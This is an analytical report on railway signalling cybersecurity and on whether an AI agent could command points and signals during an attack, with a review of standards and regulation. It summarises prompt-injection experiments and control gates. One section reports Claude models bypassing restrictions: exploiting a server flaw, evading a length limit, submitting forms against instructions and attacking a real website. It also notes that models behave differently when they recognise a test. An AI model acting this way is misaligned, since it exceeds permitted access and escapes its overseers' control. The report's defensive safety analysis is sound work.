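Bloomfield and colleagues applied this kind of thinking to the European Railway Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which combines the European Train Control System with GSM-R. Most of them worked at Adelard, the consultancy whose staff later wrote NPSA's code.

They began with the published specifications and asked, for each connection between parts of the system, what would happen if one part could no longer trust the other. From this they developed seven attack scenarios and graded each by the access and skill it needed, the damage it could do and how hard it would be to prevent. Remote attacks generally needed less skill and could spread more widely than attacks that needed local access, but they were easier to prevent.

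They then assessed a possible national system for Britain. They compared the worst result of each attack with the capability it required, and did not estimate how often attacks would happen. The capability scale ran from A, for someone using other people's tools without access to the system, to E, for experts who could build test facilities and influence insiders. In the worst case, an attack that caused unsafe train movements could kill 100 people or more. If the cause was a flaw common to many sites, disruption could then last several weeks across the country, because engineers would have to check and update every similar installation. The railway might recover within a day or two of an attack on timetabling or traffic management.

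This method shows designers where to focus their effort. The communications network is SIL 0, meaning it has no safety integrity requirement, but it carries messages between SIL 4 systems. If designers treat the network as untrusted and protect the equipment at each end, an attacker needs at least level D capability, instead of level C, to cause deaths through it.

The results are hard for outsiders to check. Bloomfield and colleagues withheld their detailed findings for security reasons, and the national assessment used a generic design because the real one did not yet exist. In a third stage, they examined real onboard equipment from several suppliers, and specialists tried to break into it. The train owners wrote the resulting recommendations into their contracts.

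### The STAIRCASE model

Bearfield and colleagues argue that the usual development process is part of the problem. It assumes one organisation controls the design and works through the stages in order. In practice, suppliers adapt existing products for each new customer, and serious safety analysis often starts shortly before approval, when changes are expensive.

The alternative STAIRCASE model requires three safety cases. The supplier presents an outline safety case before the railway signs the contract. A preliminary case then covers changes for the particular location, and a validated case gathers the evidence for approval. Security and safety requirements go through the same stages.

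Bearfield and colleagues test the idea against a 2017 failure on the Cambrian line in Wales. After a signalling computer restarted automatically, it no longer sent trains the temporary speed restrictions that gave people at level crossings time to cross. The signallers' screens still showed the restrictions as active. The supplier had adapted the software from a Spanish project, where a different configuration kept the restrictions in permanent memory.

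They think an early review would probably have exposed this difference. That is plausible, but they already knew about the difference when they applied the model, and they acknowledge that the model still needs a trial on a real project. The Cambrian failure was not an attack, but it shows a risk in responding to one. Restarting a computer is an obvious way to remove an intruder, and on this line a restart silently removed a safety restriction.

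### Patching and recertification

Safety engineers need time to assess a security patch, but Bloomfield and colleagues observe that "security decays faster than safety". A certified interlocking can run unchanged for decades while attackers find new flaws and tools that once required expert skill become easy to use.

A simple comparison shows what the decision depends on. Suppose that reassessing a patch takes 180 days. Without reassessment the patch has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a dangerous fault, and with it 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that a successful attack would be as harmful as the fault. If w is the daily chance of a successful attack while the flaw remains open, waiting is better only if

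180 × w + 0.1% < 1%,

so w must be below 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000 per day. If the chance is one in 10,000, the railway should install the patch at once. If it is one in 100,000, the railway should wait. But w is the number that nobody can measure, and it may jump on the day someone publishes the flaw.

Under NPSA's code, a railway should install an update only if it has assessed the update's effect and found it tolerable, or if the risk of leaving the flaw unfixed is intolerable. Staff should try the update on one system first and be able to reverse it. Automatic updates should happen only when the equipment is in a safe state and out of service. Suppliers can shorten the delay by agreeing the conditions for updates in advance and writing them into the safety case.

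NPSA's preferred solution is to keep security protection separate from safety functions. The railway could then update a firewall the same day without changing the interlocking behind it. This helps only against attacks that have to pass through the firewall, and the American brake link accepts radio messages directly. If the interlocking's safety case relies on the firewall to keep intruders out, changing the firewall can also affect safety, so someone has to assess the change.

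## An AI agent that chooses its own response to an attack

Railways can plan their responses to cyberattacks, but staff still have to adapt the plans to what the intruder does. An AI agent might adapt them in seconds. An agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works towards a goal by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Researchers have tested agents against intruders in an office-style network and against false data in simulated power grids. This section considers a hypothetical railway that gives an agent direct control of its points and signals and lets it decide how to respond to an attack.

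### Two meanings of an open-ended response

An open-ended response to hacking can mean that the AI is defending the railway, or that someone has hacked the AI.

A defending AI looks for signs of an intruder and devises actions that nobody listed beforehand. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes such a design for computer networks, in which one agent proposes recovery actions for the affected equipment and another translates each action into commands. On a railway, such an agent might disconnect a signaller's workstation, restart a computer, hold three trains and reroute a fourth.

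A hacked AI can still control the points and signals, but the intruder now decides which commands it sends. The AI's training no longer limits those commands.

Tests can give an assessor some idea of how well a defending AI chooses its response. They reveal little about a hacked AI, because the intruder then makes the choices. In that case, safety depends on which commands other equipment would block.

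An AI agent that responds to an attack can itself be hacked, because it has to read text the attacker may have written. Log files contain user names, file names and messages that an intruder may have typed. A language model receives these as text, just as it receives its instructions, and it may follow an instruction the intruder has hidden there. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent that reads logs to investigate an attack is therefore most exposed to hacking during the attack, when the railway is relying on it.

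### Counting states and sequences

A small station might have ten points and signals in total, each with two positions, and ten track sections, each clear or occupied. Together they have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states. A computer that examines a million states a second needs about one second to find every state that breaks an invariant.

The agent can order each device into either position, so it has 20 possible commands. If it issues 15 commands during an attack, it can choose among 20¹⁵ sequences, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁹. Checking them all at the same speed would take about a million years.

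That comparison is unfair as it stands, because a signaller could send the same 3.3 × 10¹⁹ sequences to an ordinary interlocking. Engineers don't have to check them all, because an interlocking's reaction to a command depends only on its present state. For each of the million states, they can check the effect of each of the 20 commands and of a change in each of the ten track sections. If none of these steps leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, no sequence of them can, however long it is.

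| What to check | Number | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| States | 1.05 million | 1 second |
| Every command or track change, from every state | 31 million | 31 seconds |
| Sequences of 15 commands | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 million years |

A real interlocking has far more states, but a proof can replace the search.

The shortcut does not work for an agent, because its next command also depends on everything it has read and done since the incident began. With the station in the same state, it may move the points on one occasion and leave them alone on another. Testers would therefore have to cover the possible histories of what the agent has read and done. The figure of 3.3 × 10¹⁹ leaves out the text the agent reads, and a message of only 20 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions. The figure is also based on a list of 20 commands, but an agent that writes its own code is not limited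 to such a list.

### Requests and direct command

Most of this difficulty disappears if the agent can only send requests to a certified interlocking, an arrangement that applies runtime assurance to a station. The 31 million checks then cover every request the agent could make, whatever the reason, and they remain valid if an intruder takes over the agent.

*TwinGridShield* (2026) uses the same arrangement for power grids. Its language model has no credentials for operating equipment. The model proposes an action from a closed list, and a monitor calculates what the action would do to the grid before releasing it.

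The monitor also needs checking, and a finite list of actions helps with this too. *SiLR* (2026) reports experiments that included 42,410 unsafe single actions in a simulated grid where voltage and line loading were both a concern. A monitor that added up violations across the limits let through 17,200 of these actions, or 40.6 per cent, while one that compared each limit separately let through none. Without a test of the whole list, adding up the violations might have seemed a reasonable design.

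Designers can also give an agent direct control without meaning to. An agent with administrator access to the interlocking computer could change the program that is meant to block its unsafe requests. People who respond to cyberattacks often want this access to restart or reinstall computers. Even a well-intentioned restart can be dangerous, as it was on the Cambrian line.

Direct command is useful only when the interlocking would block something that ought to happen. For example, if the contacts that detect the position of a set of points fail, the interlocking keeps the signal red even when the rails are correctly in place. An agent with direct command could clear the signal and keep trains moving, but it would need to know that the contacts had failed and that a stone was not holding the rails open. The interlocking responds the same way to both faults, so the agent would need better evidence,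 perhaps from a camera. The argument for direct command depends on the agent having better information than the interlocking at a time when an intruder may be falsifying that information.

### What the interlocking cannot refuse

An interlocking can refuse only requests that its own data shows to be dangerous. Suppose an intruder makes an occupied track section appear clear. The agent, using the same data, requests a route through that section to move a train away from the equipment under attack. The interlocking accepts the request, but this doesn't show that the route is safe, because both systems are relying on the same false report.

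*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured this effect on a simulated electricity network with 26 solar installations. If the installations export too much power, the voltage rises above its safe limit, so the operator caps their output. Xia generated 1,654 requests to change the caps, all close to the limit, and falsified the installations' data in a way that standard consistency checks would barely detect. A gate that used this data to check the requests approved 95 per cent of the unsafe ones.

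Xia's alternative gate also read four voltage meters that the attacker could not alter, at the places where the request would raise the voltage most. It approved only 3.1 per cent of the unsafe requests, but it also rejected 22 per cent of the safe ones, all within 1 per cent of the limit. Adding the same four readings to the grid's general calculation worked much less well, because the false data could still outweigh them. When Xia designed attacks specifically against the new gate and then fixed the main weakness they exposed, the gate still approved 20 per cent of unsafe requests.

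A railway might apply the idea by comparing track detection with the positions that trains report by radio. This would help only against an intruder who could not falsify both.

Xia also let Claude models make the requests. The models often checked the suspect data against the independent meters without being told to. But a planted note or an error in the network records could lead them to approve something unsafe. The compulsory gate blocked nearly all of these approvals. An agent's voluntary checks are therefore useful, but a safety case cannot count them as a barrier.

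The interlocking also cannot prevent the agent from stopping trains or keeping them stopped. The agent could hold a train in a smoke-filled tunnel in case an intruder was controlling the points beyond, and a hacked agent could stop one train after another.

### Experiments with prompt injection

An agent's developers and users can together test thousands of hostile messages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one large public trial, a contest in which participants hid instructions in emails, web pages and computer code that an agent would read while doing an ordinary job. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the hidden text told the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent performed the harmful action and left it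 out of its final answer.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once within 139 attempts and a 95 per cent chance within about 600. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn and some are more skilled than others. But for every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

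Participants knew more than most real attackers would, including the exact action they had to cause. The models have also improved since. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks reused from the contest succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

That improvement is stronger evidence about old attacks than about new ones. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set 16 AI agents to search for new attacks in 100 scenarios. The agents worked in teams of two, shared notes and saw how close each attempt had come. They could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. Their goal was always to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The action was harmless so that the test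 would measure whether the model obeyed the wrong person, not whether it recognised something dangerous.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

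The attacking agents in this table ran on Gemini 4 Argon, which was also the model under test. When the attackers ran on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash instead, the model under test resisted the first 150 attempts in each of the 100 scenarios. An assessor who saw only those 15,000 failed attempts would conclude from the usual formula, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one attempt in 5,000 succeeds. With the stronger attacker, attacks succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. The model under test had not changed, so a failure rate measured against today's attackers may be wrong as soon as a better attacker appears.

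These figures overstate the danger to a well-protected product, because the researchers switched off the Gemini models' external defences. A railway also would not knowingly allow an intruder 320 attempts with a score after each one. But an attacker who obtained the same model could test messages on it in private and use only the one that worked.

Defences that depend on the model or on filtering its text have a poor record against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. *AutoPI* (2026) notes a growing view that developers can contain prompt injection but will probably never eliminate it.

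Checks outside the model have done better so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests one that compares each of the agent's actions with a policy. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time against this check, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. Without the check, attacks in one of the three applications succeeded 58 per cent of the time. The researchers tried only one hand-written adaptive attack and call the contrast suggestive. It still favours placing the power to refuse an action where the attacker's text cannot reach it, as in a railway interlocking.

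The experiment closest to a signalling centre uses a simulated nuclear control room. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), five language-model agents with different jobs run the plant under approval rules, while an attacker sends messages through four channels and changes tactics after each reply. An attack counts as harmful only if the plant loses one of its critical safety functions. Xia reports that such attacks can cause this loss.

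### Trials of autonomous cyber defence

An agent that nobody has hacked can still do damage by defending too aggressively. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a purpose-built, office-style network of 37 virtual machines, where an automated attacker ran for two hours at a time. The defender could only switch off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

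Automated defenders took part in 134 of these trials. One defender responded to every alert by a fixed rule, and others had learned by trial and error in a simulator. Five people with experience of reading logs also tried the task, three against one version of the attacker and two against the other. The score added the penalties for machines the attacker had taken over to those for machines the defender had shut off.

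| Defender | Average cost, wide-ranging attacker | Average cost, attacker with one target |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Best learned agent | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

These figures come from trials with simulated office workers, whose normal activity set off false alerts. Against the attacker with one target, every automated defender did more harm than the attack would have done on its own. The people did best overall because they ignored most of the false alerts, but five people are too few for a firm ranking. The scoring also penalised lost service heavily, as a railway would.

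*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about power grids and water treatment, where false alarms can disrupt operations as much as attacks do.

Research on industrial control has produced better results, but under easier conditions. In *L2M-AID*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with learned agents and tested the system on 11 days of recordings from a water-treatment test plant, which included 36 attacks. The system detected 97.2 per cent of attacks. It chose from fixed sets of actions, and the agent that carried out the defence could take only reversible ones. Because the test used recordings, it could not show how closing a valve or cutting off a controller would have affected the water.

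*GridAnchor* (2026) reports a test in which actions did affect a simulated power grid. Over 16 test days, a group of AI agents without protection carried out an average of 37.7 wrong actions per run. With the proposed safeguard, they carried out none, and every voltage stayed within its limits. A simple safety filter also prevented every voltage violation, but it wasted 50.0 megawatt-hours of available power, compared with 32.7 for the proposed safeguard. Railways face the same choice when deciding whether to add AI to an already safe system to reduce unnecessary stops.

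### Models that worked around restrictions

An interlocking that refuses an agent's request protects trains only if the agent cannot get the same result another way. In October 2026, Anthropic reported cases in which its Claude models had looked for ways around restrictions. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it could not otherwise finish its task.

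Claude Mythos Preview hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used it to run its own commands there and completed the calculation. Other models used URL shorteners to get around a length limit that Anthropic had imposed partly to block attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

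If the interlocking refused a route, a signalling agent with the same habit might look for a maintenance connection, or change the track data until the interlocking accepted the request. Changing the data would be especially dangerous because the interlocking would appear to be working normally.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate for railways from these cases, because they involved websites, Anthropic judged their real impact to be minimal, and the models had no reason to think lives depended on the restrictions. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company retested every known case and its new blocking tools stopped them all. This is weaker evidence that the tools would stop cases nobody has found yet. Anthropic is also correcting training exercises that had rewarded models for working around tool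 restrictions, which suggests that better training could reduce this behaviour.

Some earlier incidents began with a mistake about what was real. Anthropic's outside partner had set up cybersecurity tests in which Claude was supposed to attack simulated targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic says the models had their normal safety training but ran without the monitoring it uses in released products. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since added a program that blocks attempts to escape a test before they run and alerts a person.

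AI models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a model with a clean test record would behave the same way in a real attack. Running more tests of the same kind does not help, because calculating reliability from failure-free tests is valid only if test conditions match those in use. The agent would have to be unable to distinguish railway drills from real attacks, yet in a real attack it would still have to know that the trains were real.

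### The reply that computers are finite too

A language model's possible behaviour is finite, like that of an interlocking, because the computer running it has a fixed amount of memory and the model can read and write only so much text. It is therefore wrong to argue that an AI cannot be certified because its behaviour is infinite. The model's developers can also remove the randomness from its choice of words, so that identical inputs should give identical outputs.

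Engineers can certify an interlocking because they can divide it into parts that hardly affect each other, and because each safety rule involves only a few devices. Having a finite number of states is not enough, because nobody can test every state of an interlocking that has 2²⁰⁰⁰ of them.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They found that testers need not list every behaviour in advance, but must divide the possible behaviour into groups so that a few samples can represent the rest. They identify eight assumptions in established methods, including this one, and conclude that AI agents weaken all eight. For example, an agent chooses which sources to consult and may keep memories between sessions, so the agent in service next month may differ from the one tested,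 even if nobody has updated it.

The reply therefore corrects the argument but does not refute it. A language model's size alone would not prevent certification if researchers learned to divide the model's behaviour into groups that reliably predicted its commands.

### The comparison with human signallers

Like AI agents, human signallers are not tested exhaustively. In February 2025, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers wrote that no EN 50128-style measure could justify using a language model in a safety-critical control system, because even the model's creators could not explain its behaviour. In *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, Jones (2025) replied to each point that the same was true of humans.

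Jones is right about the testing, but a signaller does not have direct command. The interlocking can refuse any request, whether the signaller is tired, mistaken or malicious. The comparison with a signaller is a good argument for letting an AI request routes.

The case for giving an AI direct control is harder to reject when the interlocking is out of order. Staff then move trains under degraded working, which gives a person almost direct control over train movements. A railway that allows this would need a reason to refuse the same control to an AI that had performed better than staff in tests.

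An attacker can practise on a copy of an AI model, which isn't possible with the signaller on duty. A successful attack may also work at every site that uses the same model. Dziemian and colleagues found general attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Signallers also share training and can make similar mistakes, and an intruder can deceive one by telephone, but the same trick doesn't automatically work on many others at once.

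Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access as if it were an untrusted computer account. For a railway, that would mean written rules for what the agent may do and when it must ask for help, with separate equipment to enforce them.

### A fixed menu of responses

To avoid the problems of open-ended responses, a railway could give its AI a fixed list of responses to choose from. The list might include putting all signals to danger, isolating a workstation, holding trains at the next station, handing control to a neighbouring signal box and calling for staff. Engineers could examine each response in advance, as they would for the disruption handler on a driverless train. Choosing one of five responses at each of 15 steps still allows about 31 billion sequences, but an assessor would not need to check them if each response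 was safe from every state in which the AI could use it.

A menu of commands would have been enough for the false stop signals in Poland and Taiwan, where staff mainly had to establish that the alarm was false and restart the trains. An agent can still choose badly from a menu. Nyberg and colleagues gave their agents only two commands, and the agents did more harm than one of the attackers. But a poor choice would usually cause delay, which an assessor can accept more easily than a collision.

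The menu fails when it lacks the right response. Engineers could add an entry for the train in the smoke-filled tunnel, such as requesting a route to the next station. Direct command would have an advantage only if the interlocking refused that route, no other entry helped, and no person could decide in time.

A rough calculation shows how reliable the AI would then have to be. Suppose direct command would prevent one fatal accident every 50 years on a network with 1,000 interlockings. To do more good than harm, the AI must cause fewer than one comparable accident in those 50 years, which gives a limit of

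1 / (50 × 8,766 × 1,000) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour at each interlocking.

That is in the SIL 4 range, even though the AI would be useful only twice a century. If such emergencies happened once a year, the limit would be 50 times higher, at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷.

A middle course between a menu and direct command is to let the agent propose its own response and check it before it is carried out. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), language-model agents propose ways for an industrial plant to recover from a fault. A simulation predicts the result of each proposal, and mostly rule-based checks decide whether it is acceptable. If a proposal fails, the agents receive the reason and try again. If they find no safe plan in time, the plant's ordinary safety system takes over. The agents can suggest something new, but the plant does not depend on the suggestion being good. The design needs an accurate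 simulation, and an intruder's next move is harder to simulate than a broken pump.

### Byrnes and the safety engineers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, published a broader version of this argument in February 2026. He had worked at a company with engineers who built equipment that could not be allowed to fail, such as guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor for a spacecraft flying through the sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what each part should do. For example, a sensor had to report a certain quantity every few milliseconds, within a stated maximum error and under stated conditions. The engineers could then compare test results with what they expected, and a mismatch would show that they had missed something.

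Byrnes contrasted this with a future AI able to found and run a company as innovative as Amazon. Nobody could write down what it should do on a given day, because it would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of. Byrnes still thought strict engineering methods were necessary, because the AI would have to work the first time it had real power, but developers do not yet know how to apply them. Any specification would probably have to describe the AI's motives or disposition rather than its actions.

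A railway agent is far more limited than the AI Byrnes had in mind, but part of the argument still applies. The reason to allow open-ended responses is that an attack may be one nobody foresaw, so nobody could have specified the right response in advance.

Several readers objected that engineers need only specify what must not happen. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to engineer even "don't break the law" into an AI. This reply is strong for a company run by AI but much weaker for a railway, because "points do not move under a train" is far more exact than a law, and the interlocking can enforce it without the AI's help. The reply is strong again for the train in the tunnel, where the danger is doing too little.

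Another reader thought developers should aim for very high success rates on narrow tasks. Byrnes answered with the example of a car that works 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but may fail completely in cold rain. The example applies well to a system that handles cyberattacks, because an attacker will look for the conditions in which the system fails.

Engineers who write safety cases are divided in a different way. One who works on autonomous vehicles complained that AI researchers overlook methods the nuclear and aviation industries learned through accidents, including independent challenge and clear authority to halt a system. The engineer agreed with Byrnes that nobody can list everything that might happen, and held that safe operation depends on restricting where a system works and surrounding it with several layers of protection, which is how railways already treat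 signallers and drivers.

Pan and colleagues also think established reliability methods remain usable, but they redefine some of the terms. A repair may mean retraining a model, and operating experience may have to be measured in tasks or commands instead of hours. Evidence from one configuration may no longer be valid when the model, its instructions or its tools change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that an outside supplier may update a model without telling the organisation that uses it. A railway would therefore have to control the exact version it ran, as it does for an interlocking.

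Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim that an agent will behave acceptably in service. They think more mature methods could support narrower claims, for example that an agent stays within a defined mission or cannot break a rule that other software enforces. They also recommend giving the evidence for such claims an expiry date and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

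## What regulators and standards allow

Putting AI in charge of a railway safety function goes against the advice in EN 50716, the European railway software standard, but does not automatically breach it. British and EU rules do not ban the practice outright either. The strongest warning comes from a group of cybersecurity agencies, whose guidance is voluntary.

### AI in the European software standard

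In EN 50716, CENELEC grades development techniques as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. It grades AI and machine learning as neutral at Basic Integrity, the category below SIL 1, and as not recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

A team may use a technique rated "not recommended" if it writes down its reasons and the assessor accepts them. If the team uses one of CENELEC's approved combinations of techniques instead, the assessor must accept the choice and can only check that the team applied it correctly. None of the approved combinations for software architecture includes AI.

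EN 50716, which has replaced EN 50128 for new railway software, advises against AI from SIL 1 upwards. Accounts differ on whether EN 50128 discouraged AI from SIL 1 or only from SIL 2. The confusion may come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in all industries. According to Milburn and Erskine (2019), in *Digital Train Control*, IEC 61508 is neutral about AI at SIL 1 and advises against it at higher levels.

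An AI that devised its own response to an attack would probably need other discouraged techniques. From SIL 1 to SIL 4, CENELEC advises against dynamic reconfiguration (rearranging a system while it is running) and backward recovery (resetting it to an earlier state known to be consistent), both of which are natural ways to deal with an intruder. At the same levels, it recommends the "safety bag", a form of runtime assurance.

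Traceability may be a harder obstacle than the advice against AI. CENELEC allows a team to use a discouraged technique if it justifies the choice in writing, but traceability is mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4, and a written justification can't excuse leaving it out. Traceability means that engineers can follow each requirement through the design to the code and tests that deal with it. In an interlocking program, for example, an engineer can find the lines of code that keep points from moving under a train. A neural network gets its behaviour from training data, and CENELEC acknowledges that nobody breaks a network's requirements down into parts in this way.

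CENELEC also listed four problems that, in 2023, it was not confident anyone could solve with existing techniques or those under development:

- Developers need enough training data to make it unlikely that the system will meet a situation the data do not represent.
- Testers cannot tell how much of a trained network their tests have covered, and they cannot fill the gaps by analysing its code.
- A network is useful because it generalises beyond its examples, which makes it hard to check that it has learned the right function.
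- An attacker can completely change a network's answer with a small change to its input, such as a slightly altered picture.

Much of the software around a neural network is conventional. CENELEC expects developers to write both the training algorithm and the program that runs the trained network under the usual rules.

CENELEC's draft amendment on AI was open for comment until 26 June 2026, and CENELEC plans to publish it in April 2027. The amendment would leave the AI grades unchanged because, according to CENELEC, standards for verifying AI in safety-critical work are too immature to justify relaxing the grades. It would also clarify that the table containing the grades does not strictly apply to support tools, which engineers use to write or check software. An engineer could therefore use a language model to draft interlocking code, as long as the tool met the separate rules for support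 tools and the code passed the normal checks.

### Britain's action plan

Britain's rail regulator, ORR, does not want special rules for AI. The Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), which three government ministers had requested, describes its role as applying existing safety and economic rules to the use of AI, not regulating AI itself. Four of its six actions bear on certification:

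| Action | Target date |
|---|---|
| Publish a Digital Safety Strategy and a chapter on the risks of digital systems | End of September 2026 |
| Update guidance on how existing safety law applies to digital technology, including AI | End of December 2026 |
| Report on the use of AI in authorising trains and infrastructure | End of March 2027 |
| Report on new regulatory methods, possibly including supervised, time-limited trials | End of March 2027 |

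The other two actions concern ORR's own data analysis and the data it makes public.

The Office of Rail and Road repeated the September date in its announcement, *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the strategy appeared on time. According to the action plan, the strategy would tell railways to manage AI risks in the same way as traditional safety risks, within their existing safety management systems, and would call for more cooperation between railways and manufacturers.

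A railway could in principle apply to put an AI in direct command, and would have to show that the risk was acceptable. The main difficulty is that the instruction to manage AI like any other risk does not specify what evidence an assessor should accept for a neural network. ORR may specify this in its updated guidance. A review of the main safety regulations found that many people in the industry did not know about existing standards and guidance.

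ORR will learn about AI mainly from trials in asset management, timetabling and network operations run by GBRX, the railway's strategic technology body. These trials do not necessarily give AI direct control of safety-critical systems.

ORR will also look at the use of AI in the approval process, where applicants might use it to produce evidence, assessment bodies to review that evidence, and ORR staff to assess applications. This could save time, but if all three used the same model, they could all miss the same fault.

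### How the EU AI Act reaches railways

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does single out AI. It bans a few uses, none of which is the control of trains, and places requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two conditions for AI in products:

1. The AI is a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I to the Act, or a safety component of such a product.
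2. An independent body has to assess the product before anyone sells it or puts it into service.

The requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Railway interoperability law is in Section B, along with aviation law, and there the EU has to bring the requirements into the sector's own rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) is typical in requiring the Commission to take the Act's requirements "into account" when it adopts certain detailed rules about AI safety components. This gives the Commission more freedom than a duty to copy them would.

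The Act requires human oversight, including a way for a person to stop the system in a safe state. It doesn't require a conventional interlocking between the AI and the equipment.

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI in July 2026. Under the original timetable, all of the AI Act would have applied by 2 August 2027, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include some critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI under the product laws in Annex I. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, ties the August 2028 date specifically to Section A of Annex I. For railways, these dates matter less than when the EU changes the railway rules.

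### Classifying an AI that detects intruders and commands trains

Suppose a supplier includes an AI in a new signalling system. The AI watches the network for intruders and can move points and clear signals during an attack. The European Commission's draft guidelines would probably classify it as follows.

1. **Is it part of a covered product?** Yes. EU interoperability law covers signalling and requires an independent assessment of it.
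2. **Does it have a safety function?** Yes, if the supplier intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. The Commission's examples include an AI that triggers a safe stop in dangerous conditions.
3. **Could its failure endanger people?** Yes. It could clear a signal for a train when another train is on the track ahead. This alone would make it a safety component, even if the supplier had described it only as a way to reduce delays.
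4. **Does its cybersecurity role exempt it?** No. Recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, but this AI also commands trains.

The AI would therefore be high-risk. The cybersecurity exclusion in recital 55 would not exempt it, even if it only detected intruders. The Commission notes that this recital applies only to critical infrastructure, which the Act covers through Annex III. In the 2024 text, that part of Annex III names road traffic and several utilities but not railways. Under the product laws, a cybersecurity component counts as a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property.

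Selling the detector as a separate component could still change the result. If it only alerted staff while an interlocking still blocked unsafe routes, a missed intruder might not endanger anyone. The Commission does not count a purely theoretical danger, but it does list detecting abnormal behaviour that could lead to harm as a safety function. The result could therefore depend on the purpose the supplier stated in its instructions and sales material.

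A detector that could stop trains would be harder to exempt. The Commission counts false alarms as failures but does not count mere inconvenience as endangering people. A false alarm would probably meet that test if it held a train in a smoke-filled tunnel, but probably not if it delayed one in open country.

The Commission drafted these guidelines before the EU amended the definition of a safety component to make it narrower. Under the amended definition, AI intended solely for automation, efficiency or convenience has no safety function. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the change applies from 2 August 2028. The change should make little difference in this example, because the supplier intends the AI to protect trains during an attack. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission (2026) acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice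 can give an authoritative interpretation.

### The cybersecurity agencies' guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is more direct about what AI should not do. CISA and eight other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain, published it on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as signals, pumps and generators.

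The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and a language model can invent plausible but false information. They also warn about prompt injection and the difficulty of finding out why a model made a decision.

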